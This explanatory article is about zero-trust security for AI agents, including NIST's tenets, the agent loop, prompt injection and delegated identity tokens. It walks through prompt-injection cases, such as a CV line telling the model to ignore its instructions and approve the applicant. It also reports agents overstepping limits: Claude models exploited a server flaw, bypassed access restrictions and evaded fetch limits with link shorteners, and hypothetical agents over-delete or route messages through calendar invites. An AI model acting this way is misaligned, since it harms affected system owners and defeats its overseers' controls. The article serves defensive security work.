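# Zero-Trust Architecture for AI Agents and the Problem of Prompt Injection

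## Zero trust, AI agents and prompt injection

Zero trust is an approach to computer security that checks each request for access separately, rather than trusting a user, device or program because of its network location or owner. Organizations developed it for employees on laptops and for conventional software. Since 2025, security agencies, standards bodies and companies have also applied it to AI agents. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as searching a database, editing a file or sending an email, and carries them out through tools with limited human supervision.

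Agents have a weakness that conventional software lacks, at least in this form. A language model receives both its instructions and the material it works on as text, so an attacker who can get a few sentences into an email or a web page may be able to steer the agent that reads them. Security researchers call this prompt injection. How much zero trust can do about it depends on what each part of a zero trust design inspects, and those parts predate agents of this kind.

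### From the perimeter to the single request

The older approach to security defends the edge of a network, called the perimeter. A firewall separates the company's internal network from the internet, and employees who log in can reach a broad collection of files, databases and services. The reference work on its successor, zero trust, is *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), Special Publication 800-207 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It gives two reasons why defending the perimeter is no longer enough. The first is lateral movement, in which an attacker who gets past the perimeter moves unhindered from one machine to the next. The second is that the perimeter has become hard to find, because one organization may have several internal networks, branch offices with their own equipment, staff who work from home and services in other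 companies' data centers, and no single boundary encloses them all.

The idea of zero trust existed before the name. The US Defense Information Systems Agency and the Department of Defense published a strategy called "black core", which shifted the focus from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of security professionals, publicized the term "de-perimeterization". John Kindervag, then at the research firm Forrester, later coined "zero trust". US federal agencies had programs with similar aims for more than a decade before 2020, but the technology of the time limited them to mostly static policies enforced at a few large choke points.

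Rose and colleagues define zero trust as a collection of ideas for enforcing "accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on "a network viewed as compromised". Least privilege means granting only the rights a task needs, and only for as long as it needs them. More radically, the designer assumes that an attacker is already inside the network, and so trusts a request from inside no more than one from outside.

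From this they derive seven tenets. In plain words:

1. Every data source and every computing service counts as a resource that needs protection. Employees' own phones may count too, if they can reach company systems.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it starts. A request from inside the building has to meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest rights that will get the task done. Getting into one system does not automatically open another.
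4. The decision follows a policy that takes present circumstances into account: who is asking, with what software and on what device, and possibly also the time, the place and the requester's past behavior.
5. The organization keeps watch on the condition of its devices and software. It may treat a laptop with a known flaw differently from a healthy one, up to refusing all its connections.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorization (deciding what they may do) come before access, every time. They can come again in the middle of a session, for instance when the user asks for something new or starts to behave oddly.
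7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its devices, traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call these tenets an ideal that a given strategy may not fully reach. They expect most organizations to run a mixture of zero trust and perimeter defenses indefinitely. NIST has since worked with 24 collaborators on a practice guide, *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, with example designs. Rose and colleagues also limit where the tenets apply, because an organization can impose its rules on its staff and, to a degree, on partners and registered customers, but not on the general public. This limit matters a good deal for an agent that reads mail from strangers.

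### The parts that decide, and one request through them

Zero trust needs a policy decision point, which decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point, which stands between the requester and the resource and carries out the decision.

Rose and colleagues further divide the decision point into a policy engine and a policy administrator. The engine makes and logs the decision. The administrator carries it out by generating any credential the session needs and signaling the enforcement point to open or close the connection. Some products combine the two. All these components communicate over a control plane, which is logically separate from the data plane that carries the organization's work traffic. Ordinary applications have no direct access to the components that control their connections.

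Suppose an accountant working from home on a company laptop wants to open the company's ledger. In the most thorough arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, the enforcement point consists of a small program on the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the ledger. The program forwards the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine then runs what Rose and colleagues call the trust algorithm, which uses five kinds of input to decide whether to grant access.

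The first input is the request itself, including the resource requested, the application making the request and the operating system version. A subject database holds the accountant's identity, attributes and privileges, and in some versions a record of past behavior. (A "subject" can be a person or a program; the broader term in this field is principal, which means any person, program or device that can hold an identity and rights.) An asset database holds the known state of the laptop, which the engine compares with the state it observes now. The ledger has its own access requirements, which the people responsible for the data and the people responsible for the business process should draw up together. These might include a second login factor or a ban on connections from overseas addresses. Threat intelligence adds information about attacks elsewhere, and perhaps a report that this laptop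 has been looking up servers that malware uses.

If the request is approved, the policy administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and the gateway, which may involve sending them a network address, a port and a session key. The laptop and gateway then connect and begin exchanging encrypted data. The channel closes when the accountant has finished, or earlier if the session times out or a security alert comes in. Even if the payroll database is on a neighboring machine, access to it would require a new request and a new decision.

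One version of the trust algorithm grants access only if the request meets every criterion on a list. Another computes a score from weighted inputs and compares it with a threshold for the resource. A low score may let the accountant read the ledger but not change it.

The engine can also either judge each request in isolation or take earlier requests into account. Judging in isolation is faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the role of a stolen account. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the number suddenly passes 100, an engine that tracks earlier requests can raise an alert. It might also require stronger proof of identity from an accountant who accesses the financial system in the middle of the night from an unfamiliar location. Rose and colleagues prefer this contextual approach, but caution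 that the infrastructure may not support it and that constant requests to log in again tire users.

These inputs describe the requester, the device, the resource, the general threat level and the pattern of requests. None of them records where the accountant got the idea to open the ledger. That omission is usually tolerable with a human employee.

### The implicit trust zone

Rose and colleagues call the area behind a checkpoint the implicit trust zone. The system trusts everyone and everything in this zone at least to the level set by the last checkpoint. They compare it to an airport, where passengers go through security screening and then mix with staff and aircrew near the gates. Everyone there counts as screened, and the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it.

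Zero trust cannot eliminate the zone, so the aim is to shrink it by moving the enforcement point as close as possible to the resource. How small the zone gets depends on the equipment. A gateway in front of one database leaves a zone containing only that database. Some older systems cannot communicate with a gateway of their own, so the organization has to put a single gateway at the boundary of a whole data center. That gateway may not be able to protect each system individually, and people who pass it may be able to see resources they have no right to use. The traditional perimeter is the extreme case, with one checkpoint and a zone that covers the entire internal network.

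The 2020 publication by Rose and colleagues includes a page on software that acts in place of a person, specifically programs that manage network security instead of a human administrator. They described how such programs should authenticate themselves as an open issue, and noted that a program might face a lower bar than a human, such as needing only a simple access key where a person would need several factors. They also warned that an attacker who could interact with such a program might trick it into acting on the attacker's behalf. The warning is short and general, but it fits today's agents well. NIST has since cited the publication in a concept paper on identity for AI agents, ExecutiveGov reported.

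### How an AI agent works

An agent is a language model with ordinary software around it. The software runs a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The software first assembles the context window, which is the text a language model reads when it produces its next output. This text contains the developers' standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, some facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, with the function's name and its arguments. If the output is a tool call, the surrounding software, not the model, runs the function and adds the call and its result to the end of the text. The model then reads the whole text again and produces its next output. The loop stops when the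 model produces a message for the user without another tool call.

In Bolin's example, a user asks Codex to add an architecture diagram to a project's README file. The model makes a tool call to print the file. The software runs the command and adds the file's contents to the context window along with the user's request, so the model reads whatever anyone has written in the file.

A single request can set off hundreds of such calls. The context window holds a limited number of tokens, the small units into which the software divides text. When a conversation grows past a set length, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues. So after an hour's work, the model may be reading a mixture of its developers' instructions, its user's requests, dozens of files and a condensed version of what happened earlier.

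Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how developers make data available through MCP servers and AI applications connect to those servers as clients. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) project.

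The loop is useful for zero trust because it leaves a gap between the model's output and its execution. A tool call is structured data, so conventional code can inspect it, refuse it or hold it for human review before it runs. An enforcement point can sit in that gap, much as the gateway sits in front of the ledger. The context window has no comparable gap, because text from the developers, the user and a stranger's file all reaches the model as one sequence.

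### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, summarized in IBM's *How AI can be hacked with prompt injection*, divides it into direct and indirect forms. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the text is in data that the model reads while it works, and the attacker needs no access to the system.

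A hiring tool is the standard example of indirect prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, from December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a system that asks a language model to score whether each candidate's CV meets the requirements. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application. The model treats that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

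The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. *Not what you've signed up for* (2023) demonstrated indirect injection against applications built on language models, and its examples show that the attacker's text need not look like an attack. One attack placed a first instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article and a second where a particular search query would retrieve it. Another encoded the instruction as a string of characters that a casual human reader could not understand and had the model decode it. A third put the instruction into an image.

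Web search remains one route for prompt injection, and email is another, as the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies from four other countries warn in their 2026 joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. NIST calls the attack agent hijacking when the target is an agent, because the injected text can now lead to harmful actions, where it once led only to a bad answer. A hijacked agent has valid credentials but acts on an attacker's instructions, so access checks that verify only credentials don't stop it.

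Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field on a web page and the database runs them. Parameterized queries solve that older problem. The programmer fixes the command in advance and passes the user's input separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the input as a command, whatever it contains.

David C argues that language models offer no place to apply such a fix. A database engine handles commands and data differently, while a model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Codex attaches a role to each item in its context window and ranks system and developer text above the user's, but the ranking only indicates how much weight the model should give a passage and does not stop it from acting on lower-ranked text. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete remedy like the one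 for SQL injection, and recommends that designers concentrate on reducing how often it succeeds and how much damage it does. This conclusion rests on how current models work, and a different kind of model could overturn it, but it is the safer assumption to build on until one arrives.

David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its rights by someone who lacks them. Hardy's example is a compiler that overwrote its owner's billing records because a user had named that file as the output file.

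### An agent in accounts payable

Consider a company that uses an AI agent in accounts payable, the department that pays suppliers' bills. Suppliers send invoices and questions to a shared mailbox. The agent reads them, compares them with the company's records, writes back if something is missing and prepares the payments. It has four tools.

| Tool | What it does | What comes back into the context window |
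|---|---|---|
| Read mail | Opens messages and attached invoices in the shared mailbox | Text that suppliers, or anyone else who knows the address, wrote |
| Query ledger | Looks up orders, debts, earlier payments and suppliers' bank details | The company's own financial records |
| Send email | Writes to suppliers and colleagues from the department's address | A confirmation |
| Propose payment | Enters a payee, an amount and a bank account for approval | A confirmation |

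The agent's users are the department's clerks and a finance manager. The clerks give it tasks, such as going through the morning's invoices or finding out why a bill is higher than the order. The finance manager approves or rejects the payments it proposes. The suppliers write much of what the agent reads, but they are not users. They have no accounts on the system and no authority to give the agent tasks.

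## Why security agencies and companies say agents should not be trusted by default

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the national cyber security centers of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. Its account of the risks begins with an example of an agent that deals with vendors and approves payments.

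### The joint guidance and its procurement agent

In the example, an organization sets up an agent to handle procurement approvals and vendor correspondence. To avoid friction, it gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contract files, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output and stop checking its actions. An attacker then compromises a tool in the agent's workflow that everyone considered low-risk, and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to change contracts and approve payments with its own permissions. No alert goes off, and the logs show a trusted agent taking permitted actions, so the organization takes longer to notice.

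The agencies call this a confused deputy and blame excessive rights, implicit trust between agents and weak identity controls. The scenario is hypothetical, and they give no figures for how often anything like it happens. The accounts payable agent is safer in one respect, because it can only propose payments, which the finance manager has to approve. An attacker who took over one of its tools might still get it to look up suppliers' bank details and send email from the department's address.

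The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories, each with a scenario of its own.

| Category | What can go wrong | The agencies' scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more rights than its task needs, or an attacker steals its identity | The procurement agent |
| Design and configuration | The system checks rights once at startup, or an outside component brings in rights that nobody reviewed | An attacker takes over a support agent's scheduling component, uses its stored approvals and moves on to the agents for billing and refunds |
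| Behavior | The agent takes a harmful shortcut, misreads its task or follows an attacker | An insider asks a patching agent to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs" as well, and it deletes them |
| Structural | Errors and attacks spread between connected agents and tools | Overloaded agents pass on made-up results, then pick a malicious tool that injects instructions |
| Accountability | Nobody can work out what caused an action | Several agents approve a payment between them, and scattered logs hide which one made the mistake |

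The guidance mentions zero trust only a few times. The agencies advise organizations to align their agent controls with "common Zero Trust principles" and NIST's zero-trust publication, and an appendix lists zero trust among the frameworks to use before adopting agents. The specific recommendations are closer to zero trust than these few mentions suggest. The agencies say developers should build each agent as a "distinct principal" with its own keys or certificates, and the system should refuse any agent missing from a trusted registry. Operators should verify identity and authorization while the agent runs, using "a centralised policy decision point for each request".

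The agencies show their distrust of agents mainly in their advice on what agents should do, which is stricter than most of the technical recommendations. They say organizations should never give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They use the word "untrusted" only for code, so a summary that attributes the phrase "untrusted identity" to them goes beyond the text.

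The agencies most likely mean that an organization should start with low-risk work and expand slowly, and they do recommend deploying agents in phases. Taken literally, their advice would rule out the accounts payable agent, which reads the company's financial records. But they also explain how to handle high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took them. They want a human to approve such actions beforehand, and they want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is required. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since the organization may be able to simplify or drop it.

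### Attackers who steer agents, and agents that overstep

The agencies' behavior category covers both agents steered by outsiders and agents that exceed their instructions with no outsider involved. These two problems need partly different defenses.

Prompt injection through an email or a web page is the best-known way to steer an agent. In a filing to NIST that March, Anthropic (2026) described two others. The first exploits the notes that many agents keep from one task to the next. An attacker can plant a false statement in a document and wait for the agent to save it. By the time the agent acts on the note, any filter that scanned the document has already cleared it. The second uses a tool on someone else's server. Its operator can change what it returns after the customer has approved the tool, and that output enters the agent's context window. Anthropic based these warnings on its own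 research and staged attacks, not on observed incidents. It thought that phishing and ransomware still paid most attackers better, but expected that to change as companies gave agents more access.

An agent can also do harm when nobody is attacking it. Anthropic's filing gives three hypothetical cases:

- A user wants to delete one person's emails from the last month. The agent deletes everything from the last month and everything from that person.
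- An agent without access to email gets a message to someone by writing it into the description of a calendar invitation.
- An agent that the company has shut out of its personnel system works out people's salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage.

In all three cases, the agent uses only permissions it has and pursues the goal its user set. As Anthropic points out, agents are useful because they can work out steps that the user did not spell out, and here that same ability causes the harm.

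*Zero risk isn't the job* (Clinton, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic, where Clinton is deputy chief information security officer. An agent that helped staff respond to technical incidents could read production logs, post in Slack and draft a report afterwards, but it could not change code. In November 2025 the team moved it from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. Soon afterwards, the agent found the cause of an incident before the human responder had arrived, then used Slack to ask another agent, which could write code, for a fix. A human reviewed the fix before it went live, and Anthropic now uses this kind of exchange routinely.

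The episode ended well, and the account comes from a company that sells agents, but what happened still poses a problem for anyone who reviews permissions one agent at a time. The first agent had no right to change code, but it got a change written by asking another agent that had the right. This is close to a confused deputy problem without an attacker. Clinton concludes that organizations should limit what an agent can reach and do, rather than rely on what they believe the current model is capable of.

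In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) listed four kinds of action by its Claude models that affected other people's systems. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that the company had cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

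Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check this because the company withheld the names of the affected organizations, partly at their request. The link-shortening cases are the most relevant to zero trust because the agent got past a control, the limits in the fetch tool, without anyone telling it to.

The two problems are hard to tell apart with an access check, because the agent presents valid credentials in both. Clinton calls an agent that drifts from its user's intent "indistinguishable from an insider attack" and cites a Ponemon Institute survey in which organizations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. But the remedies differ. If a malicious invoice hijacked the accounts payable agent, the company can delete the invoice and look for others like it. If the agent misread its task, there is no malicious text to find, and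 it may make the same mistake again with legitimate invoices. Much of the appeal of zero trust here is that limiting an agent's rights helps in both cases, whereas screening what it reads helps only against attackers.

### What companies and industry groups propose

Several companies and industry groups have published their own versions of zero trust for agents. Most of them also sell something that helps carry out the advice.

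Microsoft announced its version, Zero Trust for AI, in March 2026. *New tools and guidance* sets out three principles, which the company says are not new: verify explicitly, apply least privilege and assume breach. Microsoft warns that agents that have too many rights, are manipulated or are misaligned can behave like "double agents". Much of the offering is a planning workshop, which now covers 700 security controls and includes a part on AI. A separate tool automatically checks a customer's settings. In June, Microsoft added AI checks to that tool, along with guidance on agents' memory and 91 tasks for securing software development (*Advance Zero Trust for AI*).

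To act on the results, a customer would need products for identity, device management, data protection and monitoring, all of which Microsoft sells. The June announcement also explains how Microsoft's partner companies can use the workshop and the tool with their own customers. The number of controls indicates only how much the workshop covers, and neither announcement gives evidence that customers who follow the program have fewer hijacked agents.

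OWASP, a nonprofit software security project, contributed the idea that others have borrowed most, "least agency". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced the principle that December, along with a list of the main risks of agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains least agency as giving agents only the minimum autonomy they need for safe, bounded tasks. It extends least privilege, which limits what an agent can reach, by also limiting how much the agent decides for itself.

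The accounts payable agent needs to send email, so it keeps the email tool under least privilege. If hijacked, the agent could use that tool and its access to the ledger to email a supplier's bank details to anyone. Following least agency, the designers might replace the tool with a narrower one that sends a standard request for missing information to the supplier's address on file. The agent could still do most of its job, but it would no longer choose the recipient or the wording.

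Anthropic adopted least agency in an e-book that it released on May 27, 2026. Anthropic's announcement of the e-book, *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), says that it gives an eight-phase plan for implementing the controls, which it sorts into three tiers. The announcement calls the tiers Foundation, Advanced and Optimized, but Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Enforcing Anthropic’s Zero Trust for AI Agents Framework* and other commentaries report that the e-book calls them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced. A company that says it has reached "Advanced" could therefore mean the middle tier or the top one.

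Sprinto, a compliance software company, describes the e-book's Foundation tier as the minimum for any organization that deploys agents, Enterprise as the target for most sizable organizations, and Advanced as the tier for regulated settings where a breach would do the most damage. At the Foundation tier, for example, short-lived credentials that renew themselves replace permanent ones. According to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, systems at the Enterprise tier can automatically end a session and revoke an agent's credentials, and at the Advanced tier such steps become part of a coordinated response across security tools.

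Two distinctions in the e-book are useful to organizations at any tier. The first is between controls that make an attack impossible and those that only make it tedious. Tedium used to deter human attackers, but software can keep trying. The second is between hard boundaries, which code enforces whatever the model produces, and soft boundaries, which depend on the model following instructions. An instruction in the context window to ask before deleting files is a soft boundary. Resilient Cyber also counts human approval steps as soft, which is right if the model decides when to ask. But if the surrounding software holds every payment until the finance manager approves it, the control doesn't depend on the model, though the manager can still make a mistake.

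Anthropic sells the models and several of the agents that such a guide is meant to make safe. Its announcement ends by inviting readers to try a product called Claude Security. On the podcast Practical AI (2026), the hosts said the company "has a horse in this race".

Cloud Security Alliance's *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026) takes a different approach, in which an agent earns autonomy over time. The author, Josh Woodruff, runs a company called MassiveScale.AI. The framework is free to use, and the company offers help with implementation, training and certification. It asks five questions about every agent, covering its identity, its behavior, the data it takes in and gives out, where it can go and what happens if it goes wrong. It then places the agent at one of four levels, named after jobs:

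- An Intern can read and report, but cannot change anything.
- A Junior can propose actions, and a human approves each one.
- A Senior can act within set limits and notifies people afterwards.
- A Principal runs its own area and refers only unusual cases to humans.

Before each promotion, an agent must spend at least two weeks as an Intern, four weeks as a Junior with humans accepting more than 95 percent of its recommendations, or eight weeks as a Senior without a critical incident. Each promotion also requires security checks and approval from the people responsible. Any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. The accounts payable agent would be a Junior for payments, but it already sends email without approval, which the framework reserves for Seniors.

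The levels give an organization a clear way to avoid granting too much too soon, and the joint guidance also recommends increasing autonomy in stages. However, a good record is weak evidence about attacks. An agent that has processed honest invoices for eight weeks may still mishandle a malicious one. The framework requires a penetration test, in which testers try to break in, for promotion to Senior, but it requires adversarial testing only for promotion to Principal. The acceptance rate can also mislead, because a tired clerk who approves everything would push it up. Woodruff names this approval fatigue as a risk at the Junior level. A change of model can also make a good record less useful. After the change at Anthropic, the incident agent did something it had never done before. An organization that takes earned trust seriously should probably move an agent down a level or two whenever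 its model changes, but that would be expensive with new models arriving every few months.

The agencies and Anthropic disagree most about how much human approval to require. The agencies want organizations to put containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and standards mature. Anthropic argues in its filing that much of the benefit disappears if a human has to approve every action, and prefers that people set the direction, review results and step in when something goes wrong. Clinton adds that when security teams refuse to allow agents, employees connect them anyway, without monitoring or an off switch. As of July 2026, according to Clinton, an internal agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. It works on temporary machines kept apart from the company's production keys, and a human reviews its code before it is merged.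 This work is hard to call low-risk, but it has the separation and human review that the agencies ask for.

### The dispute over existing frameworks

In January 2026, NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) opened a public consultation on agent security and asked, among other things, whether NIST's existing security frameworks needed additions for agents. More than 80 substantive replies arrived in March, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup by the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank. The most common position, shared by Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks rather than build a separate regime. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, likewise asked for a risk-based approach consistent with NIST's frameworks.

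In NIST's summary of the replies, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new threats and that security worries hold back their adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that the fundamentals of cybersecurity still apply but need adapting.

According to the Technology Policy Institute, respondents worried most about indirect prompt injection. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others did not think the model's own refusals were enough, so they argued for at least one layer of fixed-rule enforcement outside the model. Okta, which sells identity services, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Respondents often recommended what they sell, so agreement among the 80 is weaker evidence than agreement among 80 disinterested respondents would be. NIST has a separate project on agent identity,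 and US guidance from October 2026 deals with sandboxes and incident response.

Anthropic made the most detailed case that NIST's documents on AI security have a gap. It argues that they deal with outsiders who attack a system and people who deliberately misuse it, but have no category for an agent that works properly, stays within its permissions and still does harm. Its main example is NIST's guide to incident response. The guide defines an incident as something that happens "without lawful authority" and endangers the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and all seven of its sample incidents begin with "an attacker". But the agent that sent a message through a calendar invitation had permission to edit the calendar, and the agent that worked out salaries read only documents it was allowed to read.

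Anthropic adds that a 2024 draft of another NIST document mentioned misaligned goals as a risk, and that NIST dropped the passage from the final version. Anthropic asks NIST for shared terms to describe such failures, so that people can count and compare them. Microsoft wants to extend the existing frameworks, but it also told NIST that the definition of an incident in one of them does not fit an authorized agent that causes harm, according to the Technology Policy Institute. This gap matters less for zero trust than for incident response, because least privilege limits a program's rights whether or not anyone is attacking it.

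*Zero Trust, Zero Citations*, an essay by a longtime writer on zero trust, is the sharpest criticism of Anthropic's e-book. It calls the e-book a commercial because the e-book names no authors and cites no sources. The essay also lists errors. The e-book traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis and then skips to NIST's 2020 publication, leaving out the Jericho Forum and Kindervag. It also says all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027, when civilian agencies had initial goals for 2024 and only the military had a list of activities to complete by 2027. The essayist considers the security advice competent but mostly old, and concludes that zero trust "didn't need a rewrite" for agents. On this view, even least agency is an extension of least privilege.

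Sean Connelly, who co-wrote the NIST publication on zero trust, was more favorable to the e-book. According to the essay, he also believes the basic tactics still apply to agents, but he recommended the e-book for supporting least agency and for its test of whether a control makes an attack impossible or just tedious. The essayist likes the test too, but notes that attackers pay for their AI models and can run out of money.

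The newsletter Resilient Cyber, whose author belongs to OWASP's group on agent security, defends the e-book on different grounds. It argues that the principles hold, but that applying them is "categorically different" when a program can improvise and be manipulated by the data it reads. It also questions whether most organizations have the foundations in place, estimating that most are still between the first and second of the four stages in CISA's zero trust maturity model, even for their human users.

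The critics are right about the citations and the history, and neither side thinks that agents overturn the principles of zero trust. But the rules are hard to write in practice. In Anthropic's calendar example, a policy enforcement point could stop the agent from editing the invitation without any change to NIST's design. Someone would first have to realize that a calendar can carry messages, and then write a rule that blocks this edit without also blocking ordinary meetings.

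## Giving each agent its own identity and limited authority

A policy decision point can limit an agent's rights only if it can identify that agent's requests. Many organizations have set up their agents in ways that make this impossible. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* describes the practices responsible, all of which are old identity management problems that companies reintroduce to get agents running quickly.

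### What shared keys and accounts hide

The first habit is sharing credentials. If a clerk gives the accounts payable agent their own login, the ledger records that the clerk opened a supplier's file even when the agent did it, and nobody can check afterwards which of them it was. The company loses non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they cannot later deny it. NIST mentions financial transactions and health information as areas that depend on it.

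The second habit is giving agents keys that last for months or years. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends to a service with each request. The service can verify that the caller has the string, but not who the caller is. A bearer token likewise works for anyone who presents it. Agents pass these strings across networks and tools, and people leave them in configuration files, notes and logs. Whoever finds one can use it until it expires or someone cancels it.

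Broad permissions cause a different problem. If the agent's token allows it to read and change the whole ledger, the ledger can verify that a change is permitted, but not that the agent's task called for it. A modern protocol does not fix this if the permissions stay broad. NIST expects agents to worsen the problem because they work faster than people, try several routes to a goal and may pick up forgotten credentials.

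The last habit is running the agent under a user's account on that user's computer, which combines the other three. The agent has access to the user's files and logins, and the operating system attributes every command to the user. The company also has trouble keeping a central list of such agents. Many developers prefer to work this way, so NIST expects local agents to remain in use and recommends confining them, for example in a tightly controlled container.

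A company can forbid these habits among its staff, but it has little control over customers who give their passwords to a shopping agent. It may not even be able to tell the agent from the customer. The FIDO Alliance, which develops login standards, is looking at ways to give agents credentials that link them to their users, but that work is at an early stage.

### From registration to a token that names two parties

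The alternative is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and rights, all tied to the person or system that operates it. Most of the standards for this predate AI agents, and they can be combined in four steps.

The company first registers the agent, recording its owner, its purpose and the maximum permissions it can ever have. The company can then use a standard called SCIM to create the agent's accounts in other systems, update them and remove them when the agent is retired.

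The second step gives the running software an identity it can prove. SPIFFE is a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to workloads, or running programs, and SPIRE is a program that implements it. When the agent's process starts, a SPIRE helper on the same machine gets details about it from the operating system, such as the account it runs under and the software package it came from. If these details match the ones registered for the agent, SPIRE gives the process a private key and an X.509 certificate, a signed document that ties a name to the corresponding public key. Nobody has to install a password. The certificate typically lasts about an hour, and SPIRE renews it automatically.

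The agent can then connect to the ledger by mutual TLS, in which both sides present a certificate instead of only the server, as in an ordinary encrypted web connection. Each side proves that it holds its private key by signing part of the opening exchange.

The certificate identifies the software making a call, but not what it may do or for whom. The third step is to issue an access token under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard for giving a program limited access without giving it a password. MCP uses OAuth as its main way to authorize agents. An authorization server issues the token, often as a signed list of named fields. The token should expire within minutes and work at only one service.

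The company can make a stolen token useless by adding an extension called Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP). The authorization server puts a fingerprint of the agent's public key into the token. With each request, the agent's software sends a short statement signed with the private key, giving the address it is calling, the type of request and the time. The ledger checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot produce the signature. The agent's software should keep the private key out of the model's reach.

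Tokens need protection whether or not agents use them. In September 2026, NIST and CISA finalized guidance on tokens, with recommendations for issuing, verifying and revoking them (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*).

The fourth step is token exchange, which records delegation, in which one principal passes part of its authority to another. The agent's software sends the authorization server two tokens, one representing the clerk and the other the agent. The server returns a new token that names the clerk as its subject and the agent as the actor working for the clerk. The standard also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the clerk. If a company uses impersonation, its logs will be about as uninformative as they were with a shared password.

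### How authority shrinks along a chain

Naming both parties does not settle how much the agent may do. Let U be everything the user may do, A everything the company registered the agent to do, and T everything the task requires. The agent's rights should be the intersection of the three, meaning only what all of them contain:

R₁ = U ∩ A ∩ T

If the agent passes part of the job to a sub-agent, which has its own registered limit A₂ and its own smaller task T₂, the same rule applies again:

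R₂ = R₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ T₂

R₂ cannot contain anything that R₁ lacks, and the same is true for every further link, however long the chain gets.

Leaving out any of the three sets causes a different failure. Without U, a clerk could use the agent to see records that only the finance manager may see, because the agent works for both. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Without A, the agent would have all of the clerk's permissions. Without T, an agent answering a question about one supplier could access the records of all of them.

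Suppose a clerk asks the accounts payable agent why a paper supplier's invoice is higher than the order. The clerk may read the records of 40 assigned suppliers, edit their contact details and propose payments. The agent works for all the clerks, so the company has registered it to read every supplier's records and propose payments, but not to edit contact details. The task concerns one supplier and requires no payment or bank details. The intersection of the clerk's permissions, the agent's permissions and the task's needs is therefore the right to read that supplier's orders, debts and earlier payments. The agent then starts a sub-agent, which the company has registered to read orders only, to compare the invoice with the order.

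| Field | Clerk's token | Agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Company's authorization server | Company's authorization server | Company's authorization server |
| Subject (for whom) | Clerk | Clerk | Clerk |
| Actor (who is calling) | None | Accounts payable agent | Sub-agent, with the accounts payable agent listed as the previous actor |
| Who may act next | Accounts payable agent | Sub-agent | Nobody |
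| Audience (where it works) | Authorization server | Ledger | Ledger |
| Rights | The clerk's full rights | Read one supplier's orders, debts and earlier payments | Read the same supplier's orders |
| Expiry | End of the working day | 15 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Key fingerprint | Clerk's laptop | Agent's key | Sub-agent's key |
| Token number | Unique | Unique | Unique |

This token works only at the ledger, so the agent needs separate tokens for the mailbox and for sending email. To get its own token, the sub-agent sends the authorization server the agent's token and proof of its own identity. The sub-agent could not use the agent's token at the ledger because it lacks the agent's private key.

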